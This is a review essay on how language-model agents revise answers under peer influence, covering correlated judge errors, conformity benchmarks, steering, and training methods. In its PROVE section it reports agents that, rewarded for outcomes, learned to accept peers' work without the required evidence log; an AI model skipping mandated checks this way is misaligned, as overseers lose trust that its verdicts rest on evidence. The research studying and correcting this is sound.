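Language models may share mistakes even when they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is the same judgment that a router needs when it labels a passage. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

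$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items. They agreed unanimously on 319, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, and newer models won't necessarily be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

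Weighting the votes differently helps only a little. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that a panel of three models outperformed a majority vote when it gave less weight to models that depended on one another. In Kohli's tests, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as running the code instead of asking another model to read it.

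### Rules too strict to permit correction

A router that requires more agreement before it changes a belief accepts fewer errors, but also fewer corrections. Alqithami measured this in simulated groups of 25 agents, where only 25.8% of agents started with the right answer. Five agents each held one token, and all agents forwarded their tokens for eight rounds. Each token's label had a 20% chance of being wrong. In one version, errors were independent across the five labels. In the other, a single shared error reversed all five. The table gives average accuracy over 400 runs.

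| Rule for using the tokens | Independent errors | One shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never (starting beliefs only) | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Whenever one side has more tokens | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Same, with at least three on that side | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Only when all five agree | 51.1% | 84.0% |

When the errors are independent, all five labels are right only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. In nearly all other runs the labels disagree, so the strictest rule blocks corrections and leaves every agent with its starting answer, which is right about a quarter of the time. The expected accuracy is therefore roughly 50%, close to the measured 51.1%. When the error is shared, the labels always agree, so the strictest rule accepts them even when they are false and gives no protection.

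A simple program that only added up the tokens was as accurate as the contract with either of the looser rules, so in this simulation the contract helped only by excluding opinions. Agents that pooled both the tokens and their neighbours' opinions were 81.7% accurate when errors were independent.

The updates also used a fixed likelihood ratio of 4, which is correct when 20% of labels are wrong. When Alqithami made half of them wrong, the labels contained no information, but the agents still became more confident. Their probabilities were less accurate than if they had ignored the tokens.

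*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports a similar problem with strict rules in a fact-checking system. A model judged each claim, and validation rules could then replace its verdict with "not enough information". Of 24 replacements, ten removed a correct verdict, five corrected a wrong one, and nine replaced one error with another. A rule meant for claims about who said something caused seven of the ten harmful replacements, and two of those seven claims were not of that kind.

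A rule that ignored unsigned testimony would have hurt the groups in Yan and colleagues' study even more. Before the agents heard from one another, no group had a correct majority, and more than three quarters of the votes were "unknown". Because the agents had no way to attach proof of what they had seen, the rule would have kept those first answers. That would have prevented the false majorities that the liar caused, but also all of the correct majorities that honest groups reached in 72.5% of runs.

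## Resisting pressure without refusing correction

A rule that keeps out false testimony can also keep out true testimony, and so can an agent's own habits. An agent that reads its peers' answers can err by giving up a correct answer to match peers who are wrong, or by keeping a wrong answer even though its peers are right. Many tests measure only the first error. Soffer and colleagues, for example, discarded every question that an agent got wrong on its own, so peers never had a mistake to correct.

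Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly by itself. Its peers then disagree with it on every question, giving wrong answers to those 60 and correct answers to the other 40.

| Agent | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Always adopts its peers' answer | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Switches half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
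| Judges correctly 80% of the time who is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An agent that never changes its answer scores perfectly on a test of resistance to peer pressure, but only an agent that resists pressure and still accepts correction gains anything from its peers.

An agent's ability to tell good corrections from bad ones can be measured as the share of its wrong answers that it corrects minus the share of its correct answers that it abandons. This difference is zero for the first three agents and 60 percentage points for the last. In Weng and colleagues' tests, it was 3 points for Qwen2-7B and 27 for Qwen2-72B. The measure is rough because an agent that gives in to almost everything, or almost nothing, will score low even if it can tell good corrections from bad ones.

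### Whether one setting governs both errors

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) argues that it is hard to build a filter that blocks an agent's harmful revisions and allows the rest. If a question has one correct answer, a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was correct, so the filter must recognise when the agent was right in the first place.

In the main experiments, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then saw a summary of votes for a different answer, sometimes with the voters' average confidence but never with their reasons. When asked why an ice cube melts in a hand, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice, but it switched after three peers chose the reverse.

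Hu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on school science questions (ARC) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The first column of figures shows how well the best available signal, such as the model's stated confidence, separated its correct first answers from its wrong ones. The second shows how well such signals separated harmful revisions from the rest. Both columns report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

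| Model and questions | Correct or wrong first answer | Harmful or other revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ARC | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TruthfulQA | 0.71 | 0.68 |

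Only Gemma on ARC did better on revisions than on first answers, and that result comes from 35 revisions. Larger models didn't clearly help. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.81 for its first answers on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. A classifier that read Qwen2.5-7B's written explanations for its revisions scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

The next table shows what these scores mean for a filter that blocks 95% of harmful revisions. The figures hold if the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an assumption Hu also makes in one simulation.

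| AUROC | Beneficial revisions that survive the filter |
| --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 13% |
| 0.72 | 21% |
| 0.89 | 54% |
| 0.96 | 80% |

A filter Hu built did catch about 95% of harmful revisions, but it blocked most of the beneficial ones too.

Hu also tried steering, which meant adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activity. The pattern came from the difference between their activity on questions they got right and on questions they got wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, moderate steering changed the rates of harmful and beneficial revision by almost the same amount, with a difference of at most 0.8 percentage points.

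Qwen2.5-3B behaved differently under the strongest steering. Harmful revisions fell from 96% to 33%, and beneficial ones from 98% to 68%. Hu does not consider this a usable filter because so many beneficial revisions were lost. That seems too strict, since the gap between the two rates grew from 2 points to 35. Some of the growth probably came from making the model revise less often overall, because revising nearly every time would have hidden any ability to tell good corrections from bad ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed no comparable improvement.

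The argument also does not imply a permanent limit on what agents can learn from one another. An agent that has no idea it is wrong can still find out by checking a peer's proof, as with the factors of 2,491. The peers in Hu's paper sent only votes, so agents had nothing to check. Hu accepts that tools, retrieved evidence and working through a problem again can help, because they add information. Changing what an agent reads before it revises its answer can also help. In Choi and colleagues' debates, hiding names cut harmful revisions far more than beneficial ones.

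Hu's formula also counts every change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even a change to another wrong answer. Changes from one wrong answer to another were common in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, and a perfect detector of correct first answers would allow all of them.

### What happens in groups

In groups of 6 to 24 agents that exchanged answers without reasons, the outcome depended heavily on the first vote. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the run. Groups that started mostly wrong did so in 0% to 32%. A simple model puts the tipping point at

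$$p^*=\frac{\mu r}{1+\mu r},$$

where *μ* is the share of wrong agents that choose the same wrong answer, and *r* is the wrong agents' confidence divided by the correct agents' confidence. With Hu's average values of 0.61 and 0.95, the tipping point is about 37% correct. In a simulation, each agent needed a filter with an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent nearly all of the confident errors in groups that started at least four to one wrong. El and colleagues' groups, which often did correct a wrong majority, exchanged reasons as well as answers.

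Preventing false unanimity helped more than filtering. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed panel. Having fewer harmful revisions doesn't show that the agents became better judges, and a panel that is split when its majority is right might also correct fewer mistakes. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and contrary agents, which is another way to preserve disagreement, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak.

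Hu also asked Qwen2.5-7B to state in advance what would justify changing its answer. This resembles a belief revision contract, but nothing enforced the commitment, and the model changed its answers about as often as before. Hu had a model compare the revisions with the commitments, and it flagged about 37% of 76 harmful revisions as violations. This was a single run with a judge from the same model family, so it is at most weak evidence that such commitments could help an auditor.

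### Telling an agent to be open-minded

The cheapest way to change how an agent responds to peers is to change its instructions. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave agents a "belief box", a list of statements in the prompt with a strength from 1 to 5 for each. They also told each agent how open-minded to be. In their model of belief change, the new strength is

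$$v'=v+\lambda a,$$

where *v* is the old strength, *a* is the force of the argument and *λ* is the agent's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. No program applies this equation. The researchers asked the agent to report its new strength after reading the debate.

They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini on 46 ethical cases from professional life. Each case came with one argument that had won a human debate and one that had lost. Agents instructed to be more open-minded changed their beliefs more often, whether they moved to the winning side or the losing one. The instruction therefore made agents easier to persuade, with no sign that it made them better at judging arguments. The equation would predict this, because *λ* multiplies good and bad arguments alike.

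The researchers then outnumbered an agent that held the correct answer to an exam question or the winning side of an ethical case. All agents had the most open-minded instructions and debated for four rounds. The table shows how often the outnumbered agent changed its belief.

| Model | Exam, 1 opponent | Exam, 3 opponents | Ethics, 1 opponent | Ethics, 4 opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
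| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

On the exam questions, three opponents changed fewer beliefs than one did in every model, although the drop for Llama was not statistically significant. Bilgin and colleagues had predicted that group size would affect how much beliefs changed, and they say the results support this. But the direction of the effect varied, and only Phi-4 on the ethical cases clearly yielded more often to larger groups. It isn't clear why extra opponents sometimes had less influence. Since every outnumbered agent started on the correct or winning side, this test can't show whether a group would have corrected a mistaken agent.

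### Separate controls for new and old arguments

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, move the calculation out of the language model. One model splits each incoming message into arguments for or against a proposition. A program gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1 and stores it. If two arguments on the same side are nearly identical, only the stronger one counts. The program then adds up the arguments in log-odds:

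$$L=\sum_i p_i\ln(1+s_i\gamma_i).$$

Here *p*ᵢ is +1 for a supporting argument and −1 for an opposing one, and *s*ᵢ is the argument's strength. The multiplier *γ*ᵢ equals a setting called anchoring (*a*) for arguments the agent started with and a setting called uptake (*u*) for arguments it hears later. The program converts *L* to a stance from −1 (opposed) to +1 (in favour) and prompts the language model to write its next message from that position.

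When *a* is 0.5, an agent that starts with two supporting arguments of strength 0.8 has a stance of 0.32. If it then receives an opposing argument of strength 0.8, its stance falls to 0.26 when *u* is 0.2 and to 0.04 when *u* is 1.

The controls worked as intended in debates about compulsory voting. GPT-4o-mini agents that began at about 0.93 ended at 0.81 when *u* was 0.2 and at −0.49 when *u* was 1. Stronger anchoring kept agents closer to their starting view.

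The two controls don't govern the two errors separately. Uptake scales every new argument, sound or misleading, and anchoring protects a starting view whether or not it is correct. Only the strength scores can distinguish good reasons from bad ones. In the tests on human data, those scores came from a model trained on people's ratings of argument quality, and a false argument can earn a high rating. The formula also limits the effect of a decisive argument. With *u* at 1, the highest value in these debates, an argument of maximum strength only doubles the odds, even if it is a proof, such as a factorisation showing that 2,491 is not prime.

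Yang and colleagues wanted to simulate how people change their minds, not to make agents accurate. They used 2,495 records of people who had stated an opinion before and after an online discussion. The engine started from each person's first opinion, processed the messages that person received, and predicted the final opinion. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on the scale from −1 to +1.

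| Participants | Number | Predicting no change | Belief Engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the arguments | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the arguments | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

Across all participants, the engine was only slightly better than predicting that nobody would change. It did much better for people whose opinions moved with the arguments, but the researchers grouped participants by their final opinions and chose separate settings for each group. In a real prediction, those final opinions would not be available for choosing the settings.

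The settings that best simulated people who didn't change their views, or who moved against the arguments, had uptake near zero. Near-zero uptake is useful for a realistic simulation, but it would make an agent that is supposed to find the right answer fail to respond to evidence, as those people did.

### Peers that used to agree with the agent

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) uses KAIROS to test both errors while also varying the model's history with its peers. KAIROS is set up as a quiz contest with 3,000 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. The model first answers each question alone. It then sees a made-up history of earlier rounds, in which its peers agreed with it 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Finally, it sees the peers' answers to the current question and answers again.

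The paper calls this history a trust level, and the benchmark's later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), uses the word "rapport". The trust level records whether a peer agreed with the model, not whether the peer was correct, so a peer that always agreed with a model that was always wrong would get the highest level.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B responded, before any extra training.

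| Peers' current answer | Revision measured | Peers never agreed before | Peers always agreed before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible wrong answer | Harmful | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Implausible wrong answer | Harmful | 26.4% | 48.8% |
| Correct answer | Beneficial | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Rapport increased both beneficial and harmful revisions, but it increased harmful ones much more. The gap between beneficial and harmful revision shrank from 35 points to 27 for plausible wrong answers, and from 41 to 24 for implausible ones. Past agreement therefore made the model more likely to change its answer and worse at judging when it should.

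The benchmark reports resistance (the share of correct answers a model keeps), utility (the share of wrong answers it corrects) and robustness (the relative change in accuracy once peers appear). An agent that ignored its peers would have perfect resistance, zero utility and no change in accuracy, so a robustness score near zero could mean that an agent judged its peers' answers well or that it ignored them.

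The design makes ignoring peers a strong strategy, because a peer is right only about a third of the time, whether or not the model is right. Each peer is equally likely to repeat the model's answer, give a plausible alternative or give a third answer, which is correct only if the model was wrong. Peers in a deployed system would hopefully be right more often.

### Prompting and training

Song and colleagues compared three ways to improve five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: changing the prompt, fine-tuning on correct answers written to a template, and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. The fine-tuning examples included peers' messages, and they tried reinforcement learning both with and without these messages.

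| Method | Average accuracy with peers |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 44.2% |
| Prompt to reconsider the first response | 48.2% |
| Prompt to be confident and independent | 52.4% |
| Best reinforcement learning set-up | 60.7% |

Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to follow their peers more. On average, the share of correct answers they kept fell by 16.3 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers they corrected rose by only 6.6 points, so their judgment got worse. In one case, Llama's 3B model corrected 94.5% of its wrong answers when peers gave the right one, up from 44.1%. But fine-tuned models could do worse than before when peers offered a plausible wrong answer.

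The prompts raised accuracy compared with fine-tuning, but in most models they made accuracy fall more when peers appeared. The prompt to reconsider improved robustness by 6% in Qwen2.5-7B and reduced it by up to 20% in Llama models. Neither prompt reliably made models better at judging their peers.

Reinforcement learning did better. The trained models kept about as many of their correct answers as before and corrected more of their wrong ones. The best version rewarded only a correct final answer and let the model reason freely. Rewarding a debate between different "voices" in the model's reasoning did not help. Including peers' messages in training made the larger models about 4% more robust and the 3B models about 4% less robust.

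This could be an improvement in judgment, but training also made the models better at answering questions alone. KAIROS bases its peers' answers on each model's own first answers, so the trained and untrained models also took different tests. The best version scored 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers, so it would still have done better by ignoring them.

### Rewarding a decision for its evidence

Rewarding an agent for correct outcomes can teach it to skip its checks. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents over ten rounds of solving a task and then reviewing each other's work. The rule was that an agent should accept its peer's work only after reading the complete log. In the main test, messages were too short to carry the log, so the rule required both agents to reject every time.

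About 87% of the work was correct, however, and the agents received accurate feedback after each round, so an agent that followed the rule learned that it had been wrong in most rounds. The agents used Qwen3.6-27B, and by the sixth round every one had accepted work without the log. The pressure came more from the score than from the peers' arguments.

PROVE is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a verdict for the evidence behind it:

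| | Accept | Reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work defective | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, an agent always loses a point for accepting work, even if the work turns out to be correct. The method also rewards agents for solving their own tasks, because they got worse at those tasks in an earlier test without that reward.

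Training cut the share of rounds in which both agents accepted work without the log from 65.0% to 1.0%. In a version where the log could be sent, the agents accepted 92.3% of work once the log arrived, compared with 92.0% before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. They also resisted pressure from an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of verdicts.

PROVE therefore made agents better at distinguishing work that came with the required record from work that didn't. The nearly unchanged acceptance rate doesn't show that they became better at finding mistakes in a log they had read. When no log could reach them, following the rule meant rejecting work that was correct 87% of the time. Strict evidence rules reject correct work when the evidence is unavailable, whether a router enforces the rules or an agent has learned them.

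Luo and colleagues note that they trained and tested only pairs of agents, in one environment with one basic rule, though the adapted behaviour carried over to a reworded rule and to different message limits. They also note that the method needs evidence that a program can check without judgment, and a channel that the agents can't tamper with. It might suit a rule that code must pass its tests before approval, but not a dispute about how to interpret a law.

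### Shielding the most reliable agent

When a developer already knows which agent is most reliable, a program can limit how much the others influence it. Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026) do this in *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts*. Each model gives a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question, and a program adjusts these probabilities using the other models' answers. The models don't read one another's messages.

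As in the earlier example of five voters, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. To protect the best model, the program multiplies the influence of the others on model *i* by a damping factor:

$$\alpha_i=1-\frac{(E_ic_i)^\gamma}{\sum_j(E_jc_j)^\gamma},\qquad E_i=\frac{\text{accuracy}_i}{1-\text{accuracy}_i}.$$

Accuracy here means the model's past accuracy in the subject, *c*ᵢ is its confidence in its current answer, and *γ* controls how strongly the program favours reliable models. Suppose three equally confident models have past accuracies of 80%, 60% and 60%, and *γ* is 1. The 80% model receives 43% of the full push from the others, and each 60% model receives 79%. The program restarts from each model's original probabilities at every step, so the same push doesn't build up over repeated rounds.

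Mehrabi and colleagues tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including some that specialised in medicine, finance or law.

| Questions | Majority vote | Most reliable model, before | Most reliable model, after | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general exams) | 73.5% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 79.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exams) | 51.0% | 52.3% | 53.2% | 55.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 37.3% | 40.6% | 42.1% | 43.6% |
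| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 57.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% | 62.8% |

The most reliable model gained one to two points of accuracy from the others instead of losing accuracy. The full method, which also weights the final answers by past performance, did even better. These gains are modest, but they show that protecting a strong model does not have to stop it from accepting corrections.

Damping alone only makes the strong model move less, whether it is right or wrong. The better choices come from records of which models have been right on which subjects and in which patterns of disagreement. The method needs those records, and it has been tested only on multiple-choice questions. It also doesn't use the models' reasons, so it would give a weak model's valid proof no more weight than a guess made with the same probabilities.
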